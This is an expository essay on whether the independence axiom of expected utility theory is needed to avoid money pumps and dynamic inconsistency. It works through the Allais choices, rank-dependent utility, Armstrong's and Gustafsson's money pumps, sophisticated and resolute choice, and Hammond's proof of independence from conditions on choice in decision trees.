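# Is the independence axiom needed to avoid money pumps and dynamic inconsistency?

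## Lotteries, expected utility and the independence axiom

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when the same chance of getting some third thing instead is added to both. A common defence of the axiom is that an agent that violates it will either be caught by a money pump (a set of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free) or abandon its own plans. The question is whether such an agent can avoid both by ranking complete plans of action and carrying out the best one.

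The answer matters because expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rests on the independence axiom. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that a gamble's worth to a person is the probability-weighted average of the subjective values of its prizes, which may differ from its average payout in money. Starmer's *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000) recounts that economists mostly ignored the idea until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in the 1940s from a handful of axioms about preference. Critics of expected utility have since had to reject at least one of these axioms, and most rival theories reject or weaken independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the most widely discussed worry about those rivals is that they leave people inconsistent over time.

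### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery, also called a prospect or gamble, is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), uses "final outcome" to mean a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so "$1M" is shorthand for a whole situation in which the agent has that money.

Lotteries can be prizes in other lotteries. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives the agent lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities converts the mixture into an ordinary lottery. For example, a 2/3 chance of playing a lottery that pays $3M with probability 1/2 becomes a 1/3 chance of $3M. Treating the mixture and the ordinary lottery as equal is a separate assumption, called reduction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists among the technical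 assumptions behind the theorem.

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, in one of their several equivalent forms, are these:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.
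- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every probability p above 0.

Each of these axioms has its critics. Completeness requires an agent to have a view about every pair of options, and many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. People tend to resist this when the outcome is death, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. The dispute here is about independence, and the agent in the running example below satisfies the other three axioms.

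The theorem runs as follows. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

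U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything or to feel some amount of satisfaction that u measures.

Whether the four axioms yield expected utility depends on how independence is worded. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) distinguishes several versions. Under the weakest, someone who prefers A to B must not prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with A, but may be indifferent between them. This version is too weak to yield expected utility, even with the other three axioms. The version in the list above, which Gustafsson takes from a proof that Jensen published in 1967, is strong enough.

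### Why independence makes preferences linear in probability

Suppose the only outcomes are $0, $1M and $3M, and an agent satisfies all four axioms. Continuity and the other axioms guarantee that some chance of $3M, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good for the agent as $1M for certain. If that chance is 60%, we can set u($0) = 0, u($3M) = 1 and u($1M) = 0.6.

A lottery with a 1/2 chance of $1M, a 1/4 chance of $3M and a 1/4 chance of nothing can be simplified by replacing the $1M prize with a ticket for the 60% chance of $3M. By independence, the agent is indifferent to the swap. (The axiom as worded is about strict preference, but together with the other three axioms it implies the same rule for indifference.) The new lottery can only pay $3M or nothing, and the chance of $3M is 1/4 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.55. Every lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced in this way to some chance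 of $3M. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger one.

The swap is the contentious step because it requires that a ticket worth exactly $1M to the agent on its own be worth the same as part of a larger lottery, whatever else that lottery contains. An agent who cares about the lottery as a whole, for instance about whether it carries any risk of ending with nothing, has a reason to refuse the swap.

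Once the swap goes through, the value of a mixture is the same mixture of the values:

U(pA + (1 − p)C) = pU(A) + (1 − p)U(C).

Expected utility is linear in probability, so subtracting the value of the mixture with B from the value of the mixture with A cancels the C terms and leaves p[U(A) − U(B)]. The sign of this difference cannot depend on C or on how large p is.

The probability triangle is a standard picture of the same fact. Each lottery over three outcomes is a point whose horizontal coordinate is the probability of the worst outcome and whose vertical coordinate is the probability of the best. Curves join lotteries between which the agent is indifferent, and preference increases towards the upper left. Completeness, transitivity and continuity guarantee that such curves exist but put almost no restriction on their shape. As Starmer explains, adding independence forces the curves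 to be straight, upward-sloping and parallel, so only their slope can differ between people. A steeper slope means more aversion to risk.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. It consists of four gambles, shown here in Gustafsson's layout, with the probabilities along the top.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
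| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

The first choice is between Gamble 1, which is $1M for sure, and Gamble 2, which offers a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1M (Gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $5M (Gamble 4). Many people take Gamble 1 in the first choice and Gamble 4 in the second. They usually explain that a 1% risk of nothing isn't worth taking when they could have $1M for sure, whereas in the second choice they will probably get nothing anyway and may as well try for the larger prize.

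No assignment of utilities fits both choices. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0),

which simplifies to 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0), which simplifies to the opposite inequality.

The first two columns show the clash with independence itself. Given that one of them comes up, Gambles 1 and 3 pay $1M for certain, and Gambles 2 and 4 pay $5M with probability 10/11. The last column adds an 89% chance of the same outcome to both gambles in a pair, $1M in the first pair and nothing in the second. So if the agent prefers the certain $1M to the 10/11 chance of $5M, independence requires it to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. If it prefers the 10/11 chance, independence requires it to prefer Gambles 2 and 4. Gustafsson points out that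 if the agent is indifferent between the two, its preferences do not violate the strict-preference version of the axiom on its own, and the contradiction arises only with further conditions.

Allais found a second, simpler pattern that avoids this complication. Many people would rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of $4,000, yet would rather have a 20% chance of $4,000 than a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and Starmer reports that numerous experiments have found it. Such experiments are evidence about how people choose. Whether those choices are irrational is a separate question, which Starmer deliberately leaves aside.

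### The running example

The example used from here on has the same common-ratio structure and comes from *Money-Pump Arguments*, where it introduces the discussion of independence. Let A be $1M for sure, B a 1/2 chance of $3M (otherwise nothing), and C nothing. Let E be an event with probability 2/3. The agent prefers A to B because it does not want to risk getting nothing. But it prefers "B if E, otherwise C", a 1/3 chance of $3M, to "A if E, otherwise C", a 2/3 chance of $1M, since both now carry a risk of nothing and $3M is the better prize.

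This violates independence directly, and in its weakest version, since the agent's preference between A and B reverses when the same one-third chance of C dilutes both. Either preference alone is quite compatible with expected utility. A person for whom the second and third million matter much less than the first will take A over B, and so will the agent of the previous derivation, with its 0.6 against 0.5. But that agent also prefers the mixture with A, by 0.40 to 0.33. For any utility function at all, preferring A to B means

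u($1M) > ½u($3M) + ½u($0).

Multiply both sides by 2/3 and add ⅓u($0), and the result is

⅔u($1M) + ⅓u($0) > ⅓u($3M) + ⅔u($0),

so the mixture with A must have the higher expected utility. No choice of u can give the preferences of the example.

John Quiggin proposed a different formula, rank-dependent utility, in 1982, and it is now one of the most popular alternatives to expected utility among economists. The agent still has a utility function u, but also a weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Each outcome of a lottery has the weight w(the probability of that outcome or a better one) minus w(the probability of a strictly better one). The value of the lottery is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its weight. If w(p) = p, the weights are the probabilities themselves and the formula is expected utility. If u($0) = 0, a chance p of x with nothing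 otherwise is worth w(p)u(x).

The weights are based on the probability of "that outcome or a better one" because applying w to each outcome's probability separately can make an agent reject a lottery that cannot pay less than the alternative and may pay more. Suppose w(p) = p/(2 − p), so that w(½) = ⅓. Applied separately, w would give a lottery with a half chance of $1M and a half chance of $1M plus one dollar weights of ⅓ and ⅓, and the agent would choose a certain $1M instead. With rank-dependent weights, the lower prize gets ⅔ and the higher gets ⅓. These add up to 1, so the agent no longer turns the lottery down. In an even gamble, this agent gives the worse outcome twice the weight of the better one.

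With that weighting function, and with u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($3M) = 2.8, the example comes out as follows.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Rank-dependent value |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1M for certain | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| B | 1/2 chance of $3M | 1/3 × 2.8 = 0.933 |
| A if E, otherwise C | 2/3 chance of $1M | 1/2 × 1 = 0.50 |
| B if E, otherwise C | 1/3 chance of $3M | 1/5 × 2.8 = 0.56 |

In both pairs, the riskier option has half the safer option's chance of winning. For an expected-utility agent, halving a chance always halves its weight. Here, halving a certainty cuts the weight from 1 to 1/3, a loss of two-thirds, while halving a 2/3 chance cuts it from 1/2 to 1/5, a loss of three-fifths. The $3M prize is large enough to make up for the second loss but not the first. With this w, any value of u($3M) between 2.5 and 3, not just 2.8, gives the same preferences.

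In the probability triangle, A and B are the ends of a line with slope 1, and the two mixtures are the ends of a shorter line with the same slope, further to the right. Someone with parallel indifference lines would have to prefer the safer lottery in both pairs or the riskier one in both.

This agent's utilities are nearly proportional to the money, so its caution comes almost entirely from w. Expected utility theory does not separate this kind of caution from the diminishing value of extra goods. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person cannot tolerate more than one cup of coffee, while another enjoys every cup as much as the last but cares a lot about being sure of one. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two or none, for different reasons, but under expected utility theory both get the same kind of utility function, in which the second cup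 adds less than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory of the rank-dependent family on these grounds, as an account of what it is rational to prefer and not merely of what people do prefer.

### Decision trees, complete plans and dynamic consistency

So far the agent has chosen once, before any uncertainty is resolved. Money pumps and abandoned plans require more than one stage. A decision tree represents a problem in stages, with choice nodes, where the agent acts, and chance nodes, where a random event determines the path. The tree for the running example starts with a chance node. With probability 1/3, event E does not occur and the agent gets C. With probability 2/3, E occurs and the agent reaches a choice node, where it can take A or B.

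A complete plan specifies what the agent does at every choice node it might reach. In Gustafsson's definition, the agent follows the plan only if it would choose accordingly at each of those nodes, including any that chance never brings it to. This tree has two complete plans, "take A if E occurs" and "take B if E occurs". Each yields one of the two mixtures as its lottery over final outcomes. The first plan gives a 2/3 chance of $1M, and the second gives a 1/3 chance of $3M. So at the outset the agent ranks the plan to take B above the plan to take A, by 0.56 to 0.50.

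Suppose E occurs. The agent now has to choose between A and B. If it values them as it would in any other setting, it prefers A, valuing A at 1 and B at 0.933. But the plan it liked best at the start requires it to choose B.

Dynamic consistency is the absence of such a conflict, but authors use the phrase in two senses. In the weaker sense, the agent follows the plan it chose at the outset. In the stronger sense, its ranking of plans at the outset agrees with its later ranking of the remaining options. An agent that switches to A after E is inconsistent in both senses. An agent that still prefers A but takes B because that was the plan is consistent only in the weaker sense. An agent whose preference shifts to B after E is consistent in both senses, though at node E it no longer ranks A and B as it would have if it had faced only that choice from the start.

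An expected-utility agent never has to choose between following its best plan and acting on its preference after E. Its two plans have expected utilities of ⅔U(A) + ⅓U(C) and ⅔U(B) + ⅓U(C), so the better plan prescribes whichever of A and B the agent prefers after E.

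## How violating independence can lead to a sure loss

The agent in the running example initially ranks the plan to take B above the plan to take A, but after E it prefers A to B. A trader who knows this can charge the agent once for each preference. Suppose the agent starts with "A if E, otherwise C", which it values at 0.50. Before anyone knows whether E will occur, the trader offers to replace A with B for a fee. The agent values "B if E, otherwise C" at 0.56, so it will pay up to 0.06 in utility. If E then occurs, the trader offers to change B back to A for another fee. The agent values A at 1 and B at 0.933, so it will pay up to 0.067 more.

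(A fee here lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount. Because rank-dependent weights add up to 1, it lowers the value of the whole lottery by that amount too.)

With fees of 0.05 each, the agent ends up with A less 0.10 if E occurs and C less 0.05 if it doesn't. If it had refused both offers, it would have had A or C in full, so it is poorer whether or not E occurs. If utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, each fee is worth $50,000.

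Two kinds of agent can be exploited this way. A myopic agent treats every offer as if it were the last. A naive agent compares all its plans and starts on the one that looks best now, without considering whether it will follow through. Here that plan is to accept the first offer and refuse the second, and the plan is worth 0.51 after a fee of 0.05. The naive agent abandons it when E occurs.

### Armstrong's theorem on weak pumps

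The same trick works against every violation of independence, as long as the agent judges each offer separately. Stuart Armstrong proved this and a converse in *Money pumping* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong's money pump is a series of trades that leaves the agent where it started. The agent finds every trade at least neutral and at least one advantageous, and the trader charges a little for the advantageous one.

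In a strong pump, the agent ends up with the same assets and lotteries it began with, and none of the lotteries has paid out in the meantime. The trader can therefore repeat the trades immediately until the agent runs out of money or changes its preferences. In a weak pump, the agent ends up with what it would have had without trading, but some lotteries may have paid out, so the trader collects only once per set-up. The pump in the running example is weak because E must be settled between the two trades.

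Armstrong shows that an agent with complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. An agent that violates only independence therefore can't be made to lose money repeatedly in this way. An agent with complete, continuous and transitive preferences is immune to weak pumps if and only if its preferences also satisfy independence.

The proof uses a reworded axiom, which Armstrong calls Independence II. For any lotteries W, X, Y and Z and any probability p:

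if pW + (1 − p)Y is preferred to pX + (1 − p)Z, then W is preferred to X or Y is preferred to Z.

In other words, an agent can prefer one mixture to another only if it prefers what the first gives in at least one branch. Expected utility implies this rule. When Y and Z are the same lottery, the rule reduces to ordinary independence, because no lottery is preferred to itself. The agent in the running example breaks the rule because it prefers "B if E, otherwise C" to "A if E, otherwise C", even though it doesn't prefer B to A and gets C in the other branch either way.

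Independence protects an agent that trades its lottery for one it prefers. If the agent satisfies Independence II, there is at least one branch after the draw in which it holds something strictly better than it would have held without the trade. The trader can't return it to its original position in that branch, because the agent would have to accept something worse. So no series of acceptable trades is certain to bring the agent back to where it started, however many draws follow.

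Suppose the agent violates Independence II: it prefers pW + (1 − p)Y to pX + (1 − p)Z, although X is at least as good as W and Z is at least as good as Y. The agent starts with the mixture of X and Z. For a small fee, the trader offers a binding contract to replace X with W and Z with Y after the draw. The agent signs because it prefers the new mixture. After the draw, the trader offers to swap W back for X, or Y back for Z, and the agent accepts because it finds what it gets at least as good. It ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus the fee. Armstrong later added that this half of the proof works without continuity, though the half about immunity may not.

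The agent in this proof signs the contract without considering what it will do after the draw. Armstrong points out that an agent that violates independence can instead look ahead, anticipate the trader's plan and compensate for it, and may then behave as if it satisfied the axiom.

### How foresight defeats the naive pump

A convincing money pump has to work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance because, according to *Money-Pump Arguments*, losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. But an agent that knows the offers can reason backwards from the last one. In the running example, it sees that if it holds B when E occurs, it will pay to change B back to A. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave it with A less two fees if E occurs and C less one fee otherwise. With fees of 0.05, this is worth 0.425 to the agent, against 0.50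 for what it already has, so it refuses the first offer.

This way of choosing is called backward induction or sophisticated choice. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces it to a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Strotz about consumers whose tastes change over time. Peter Hammond, also an economist, later illustrated it with a person tempted by an addictive drug. The person would most like to take the drug for a while and stop before it does harm, but would rather abstain than become an addict. Anyone who starts, however, will not want to stop. A naive chooser starts, planning to stop, and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated chooser foresees that they wouldn't stop and so abstains.

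Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls sophisticated choice a second-best procedure. The agent rules out every plan it foresees it won't carry out, which may include its favorite, and takes the best of the rest. The abstainer is dynamically consistent in the weaker sense that it follows the plan it adopted, but it never adopts the plan it likes best. In the running example, with a fee of 0.05, the plan to get B and keep it is worth 0.51, but the agent settles for 0.50 because it foresees that it wouldn't keep B.

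Because it looks ahead, the agent misses an improvement with this trader but loses nothing it already had. A trader who knows that the agent looks ahead can offer it a different set of trades.

### The upfront pump

The Independence Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* turns the agent's foresight against it. The agent now starts with the lottery it likes better, "B if E, otherwise C", and knows the whole tree:

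1. At the outset, the trader offers to exchange the lottery for a slightly worse version, in which every outcome is worse by a cost k. If the agent accepts, it has no more choices to make. It gets B less k if E occurs and C less k if E does not.
2. If the agent declines, chance settles E. If E does not occur, the agent gets C and the matter ends there.
3. If E occurs, the trader offers to exchange B for A, free of charge.

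The agent reasons backward from the last step, where it would take A because it values A at 1 and B at 0.933. Declining the opening offer therefore amounts to choosing "A if E, otherwise C", which is worth 0.50. Accepting is worth 0.56 − k, where k is the cost of accepting, so the agent accepts at any cost below 0.06. For example, at a cost of 0.05, the agent pays because accepting is worth 0.51 and declining is worth 0.50.

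The agent could have declined both offers and kept "B if E, otherwise C" without paying anything. Because the same event E settles both branches, the agent ends up exactly k worse off in every state than if it had done so. The trader never has to make the later offer, because the agent has already paid to avoid an exchange that it would have been glad to make.

The agent would pay even more to avoid a worse exchange. Suppose the trader charges 0.06 to change B to A. The agent would still accept after E, because the change is worth 0.067 to it. Declining at the outset is then worth only 0.47, and the agent will pay up to 0.09 to avoid doing so.

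A naive agent loses no money in this tree. It declines the opening offer because it plans to keep B, then takes A if E occurs. The trader therefore needs one tree for naive agents and another for sophisticated ones. The argument requires only that each kind of agent could face a tree that costs it money, so needing two trees does not weaken it.

The economist Ken Binmore objected that backward induction requires an agent to trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answered this objection for cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A). In their decision tree, every choice that backward induction recommends leaves the agent with no further choices, so the argument doesn't rely on what an agent would do after a mistake.

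The Independence Money Pump works the same way. Suppose declining the opening offer is rational. Then the agent can reach the later choice without having made a mistake, so it will choose rationally there and take A. But if it foresees this, it prefers accepting the opening offer to declining it, so declining was not rational after all.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, build a similar pump for any sophisticated agent that foresees a reversal in its preferences. Such an agent prefers X to Y now, but knows that once it learns whether E is true, it will find Y at least as good as X either way. The paper focuses on people who prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones, but the running example has the same pattern. There, X is "B if E, otherwise C" and Y is "A if E, otherwise C". If E is true, the agent prefers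 Y, and if it isn't, both lotteries give C.

### A pump for the Allais choices

The Allais choices require a different tree. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 may be indifferent between a certain $1M and a 10/11 chance of $5M, and so have no preference between A and B for the trader to exploit.

Gustafsson's 2020 paper adapts an argument that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. A coin toss settles which of two choices the person faces. On heads, they can pay a small amount for Gamble 1 or take Gamble 2 for free. On tails, they can pay a small amount for Gamble 4 or take Gamble 3 for free. If the amounts are small enough, the person pays whichever way the coin lands. The table gives the overall chances before the toss.

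| Plan | $5M | $1M | Nothing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 on heads, Gamble 4 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | always |
| Gamble 2 on heads, Gamble 3 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | never |

The person pays to follow a plan that gives the same chances as the other plan. This is not yet a money pump, because the costly plan does better in some states. For instance, if the coin lands heads, there is a 1% chance that Gamble 1 pays $1M when Gamble 2 would have paid nothing.

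In the 2022 version, the person starts with "Gamble 2 on heads, Gamble 3 on tails" and can pay a small fee before the toss to lock it in. If they don't, the trader will offer an exchange after the toss for twice the fee: Gamble 1 for Gamble 2 on heads, or Gamble 4 for Gamble 3 on tails. The person foresees accepting either exchange, which would leave them with the same overall chances as locking in, but with two fees paid instead of one. So they pay to lock in, and end up one fee poorer in every state than if they had turned down every offer.

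This money pump wouldn't work on the agent in the running example, because that agent doesn't make the Allais choices. It values $5M at 2.8 or more, so it values Gamble 2 at 1.07 or more and prefers it to Gamble 1, which it values at 1.

The Allais pump needs a dominance principle that the pump for the running example does not. Suppose the outcomes of two lotteries can be paired so that both outcomes in each pair are equally probable. If one lottery's outcome is worse in every pair, the agent must prefer the other lottery. *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that even risk-averse agents can accept this principle, and notes that Buchak, who thinks the Allais choices are rational, accepts a stronger one. But the dominance principle assumes that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, not which events produce them, so an agent that rejects reduction could reject the principle too.

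### What the arguments assume

The two pumps for agents with foresight share six premises:

- At every choice node that it can reach without an irrational choice, the agent chooses rationally, and it expects to do so.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept by refusing every offer.
- If the agent prefers X to Y, it would still prefer X with some small cost attached.
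- Whether a choice at a node is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node (separability).
- The sequence of offers could occur.
- If a combination of preferences would force the agent to be irrational in some possible situation, the combination is irrational in every situation.

The last premise means that an agent can't defend its preferences by pointing out that it will probably never meet such a trader. Gustafsson holds that someone's rationality should not depend on the circumstances they happen to face.

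These premises rule out preferences like those in the running example, which violate even the weakest version of independence. But that version is too weak to yield expected utility, and establishing the stronger versions takes more argument. In the table, "the A mixture" means "A with probability p, otherwise C", and "the B mixture" means the same lottery with B in place of A.

| Version of independence | Pattern it forbids | Further premises |
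|---|---|---|
| Weakest version | Preferring A to B, but the B mixture to the A mixture | None |
| Version that the Allais choices violate | Preferring the A mixture to the B mixture, but reversing this when another outcome replaces C in both | The dominance principle for paired outcomes |
| Version in the expected utility theorem | Preferring A to B without preferring the A mixture to the B mixture | Completeness, transitivity and stochastic dominance |
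| Strongest version | Also, being indifferent between A and B but not between the mixtures | The three above, and the principle that any added cost makes a lottery worse |

The version in the theorem is the important one. Completeness rules out an agent that can't compare the two mixtures, which leaves an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures. To pump this agent, we can make A slightly worse but keep it good enough that the agent still prefers it to B. By stochastic dominance, which here means that worsening one possible prize makes a lottery worse, the agent prefers the mixture with the original A to the mixture with the worsened A. By transitivity, it also prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with the worsened A. Since it still prefers the worsened A to B, its preferences have the same pattern as in the running example, so the upfront pump applies.

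An argument against the agent in the running example can assume these extra premises, because the agent's rank-dependent preferences satisfy all of them. A general defence of expected utility also has to justify the premises, and Gustafsson offers separate money pumps for completeness and transitivity.

The shared premises are more controversial. Buchak and others object that an agent facing an upfront pump can't choose the free plan at the outset, because it can't make its later self turn down the exchange, so paying is the best it can do given its preferences. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable but blames the preferences, because they make the free plan unavailable.

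The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that the argument relies on two incompatible standards of success. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always pursue the prospect it most prefers at the time. The complaint about the wasted fee makes sense if the agent should do well by its initial preferences over the prospects available at the start. These standards conflict for an agent that violates independence once E has occurred, because it now prefers A although it initially ranked B higher. Gustafsson replies that an agent that can't meet both standards is irrational, which is what the argument was meant to prove, and that an expected-utility agent never faces the conflict.

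This reply works only against an agent that accepts both standards. An agent that judges itself only by its initial ranking will keep B and pay nothing. One that judges itself only by its current preferences will pay, but by its own standard it has done nothing wrong.

According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), earlier writers had argued that agents who violate expected utility end up "making book against themselves". The economist Mark Machina objected that such arguments presuppose separability over time, which these agents reject.

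### What counts as a money pump

Some of the disagreement over whether sophisticated agents are safe comes from how a money pump is defined. On the usual definition, the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* adds that the agent must have been able to keep it by turning down every offer. Gustafsson includes this condition because, with an infinite series of trades, even clearly rational preferences can lead to a worse result than some other available sequence of choices. Elga and Gustafsson use nearly the same definition, on which the agent gives up, for no gain, what it could have kept for free.

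Armstrong's definition excludes the upfront pump because it requires the agent to find each trade at least neutral. The agent considers "B if E, otherwise C" minus 0.05 worse than the same lottery without the deduction, and it accepts the exchange only because it foresees what it would do if it refused. So Armstrong's theorem does not settle whether a trader can exploit an agent with foresight.

The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which argues for dropping the axiom, originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. It had described a pump like the naive one, in which the agent pays to adopt a plan and pays again to abandon it. A sophisticated chooser never adopts a plan that it will abandon, so it never makes both payments. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that a money pump, as usually defined, needs only one payment. In the upfront pump, the agent pays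 once, in a single trade, and breaks no plan, but is still poorer in every state. The essay now accepts the correction in a note and claims immunity only for resolute choosers, who carry out the plan they adopted at the start even where they would otherwise have chosen differently.

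## The assumptions about choice over time that imply independence

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that independence follows from a set of conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. The agent in the running example must therefore break at least one of those conditions, even if nobody ever tries to exploit it. Unlike a money pump argument, the theorem doesn't require a trader, a fee or the judgement that paying the fee is irrational.

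Howard Raiffa had made a similar argument informally in 1968. In Raiffa's example, as Lotito describes it, someone will draw a ball at 9:00 from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball wins a choice, at 9:05, between $1M for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5M. At 8:55 the person must announce which they would take. It is natural to think that the choice at 9:05 would not depend on what the orange prize was, and that the announcement at 8:55 would match the choice at 9:05.

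But the announcement is also a choice between Allais's Gambles 1 and 2 if the orange prize is $1M, and between his Gambles 3 and 4 if it is nothing. Someone who takes Gambles 1 and 4 would announce the certain $1M in the first case and the chance of $5M in the second. That person has to answer yes to at least one of the questions.

### Hammond's premises

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restated the theorem for trees in which all the probabilities are known. The trees are finite, and every branch at a chance node has a probability above zero. (If a tree could lead with probability zero to a choice between A and B, neither move would affect the overall lottery. Judging the moves by that lottery would make both acceptable, and the agent would end up indifferent between everything.)

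A rule lists the acceptable moves at every choice node of every tree. It may list more than one, but it never lists none. Hammond does not assume that the agent has preferences, but reads them off the rule: the agent finds A at least as good as B if taking A is acceptable when the only decision is between A and B. The rule has to satisfy these premises:

- Full range of trees: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree with the given outcomes, including trees that nobody will ever face.
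- Separability: the acceptable moves at a node are the same as they would be if the tree began there.
- Tree equivalence: if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.

Hammond's own names for separability and tree equivalence are "consistency" and "consequentialism". Other authors use both words differently.

Hammond considers separability "almost tautological". When the agent reaches a node, it only has the rest of the tree left to decide about, so an earlier instruction to choose differently does not bind it. Hammond allows one exception, for an agent to whom keeping its resolutions matters in itself, but thinks the outcomes should then include whether it kept them.

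This reply limits what the theorem can show. If taking B after planning to take it counts as a different outcome from simply taking B, then the choice after E is no longer between A and B, and the theorem does not connect the agent's preferences in the two situations. Hammond accepts that tree equivalence becomes a tautology if outcomes can include anything, and would rather argue about what belongs in the set of outcomes.

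Hammond opens his 1988 paper, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Isaac Levi, by calling it an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of decision theory that acts are valued by their consequences. Tree equivalence is a stronger premise because it adds that the shape of the tree makes no difference. An agent could care only about outcomes and their probabilities and still violate it, as the sophisticated agent does. That agent would commit itself to B at the outset if it could, but when the tree leaves the choice until after E, it expects to take A.

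Hammond finds the lotteries available in a tree by working backwards from the end. At a choice node, the agent can have any lottery available after one of the possible moves. At a chance node, the agent can have any combination of one lottery from each branch, and reduction turns that combination into a single lottery. Hammond does not list reduction as a premise, but tree equivalence relies on it.

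### The proof of independence

Take any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above 0, and compare three trees.

| Tree | What happens |
|---|---|
| Small | The agent chooses A or B |
| Staged | With probability p, the agent chooses A or B; otherwise it gets C |
| One-shot | The agent chooses pA + (1 − p)C or pB + (1 − p)C |

Suppose the agent prefers A to B.

1. In the small tree, A is the only acceptable move, because this is what preferring A means. The full range of trees guarantees that the rule covers this tree and the other two.
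2. Once the agent reaches the choice node of the staged tree, what remains is the small tree. By separability, A is the only acceptable move there too.
3. Acceptable behaviour in the staged tree therefore gives the agent A with probability p and C otherwise. By reduction, this is the lottery pA + (1 − p)C.
4. The staged tree and the one-shot tree make the same two lotteries available. By tree equivalence, pA + (1 − p)C is the only acceptable choice in the one-shot tree as well.

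So the agent prefers the mixture with A to the mixture with B, as independence requires. If it is indifferent between A and B, both moves are acceptable at every step, so it is also indifferent between the mixtures. The proof therefore establishes the strongest version of independence, for which the money-pump argument needed several further premises.

In the running example, p is 2/3. The agent takes A in the small tree and the mixture with B in the one-shot tree, so one of the assumptions the proof uses to link these choices must fail. Which one fails depends on what the agent does in the staged tree if E occurs.

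If the agent takes A, it satisfies separability, but step 4 of the proof fails because the agent gets a 2/3 chance of $1M from the staged tree and a 1/3 chance of $3M from the one-shot tree, even though both lotteries were available in both trees. If the agent takes B, it satisfies tree equivalence, but step 2 fails because it would have taken A in the small tree. The agent's ranking of lotteries does not determine whether it takes A or B. Naive and sophisticated agents take A, while a resolute agent takes B.

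The proof could also fail at step 3 if the agent distinguishes a lottery resolved in stages from a one-stage lottery with the same probabilities. It could fail at step 1 if rational choice need not cover every decision tree.

### Completeness, transitivity and continuity

The same premises imply that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness follows almost immediately, because at least one of A and B is always acceptable under the rule when they are the only options. In the comments on a summary of the theorem in Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that this only shows that the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. An agent that could not compare A and B, and picked one arbitrarily, would behave just like an agent that found them equally good.

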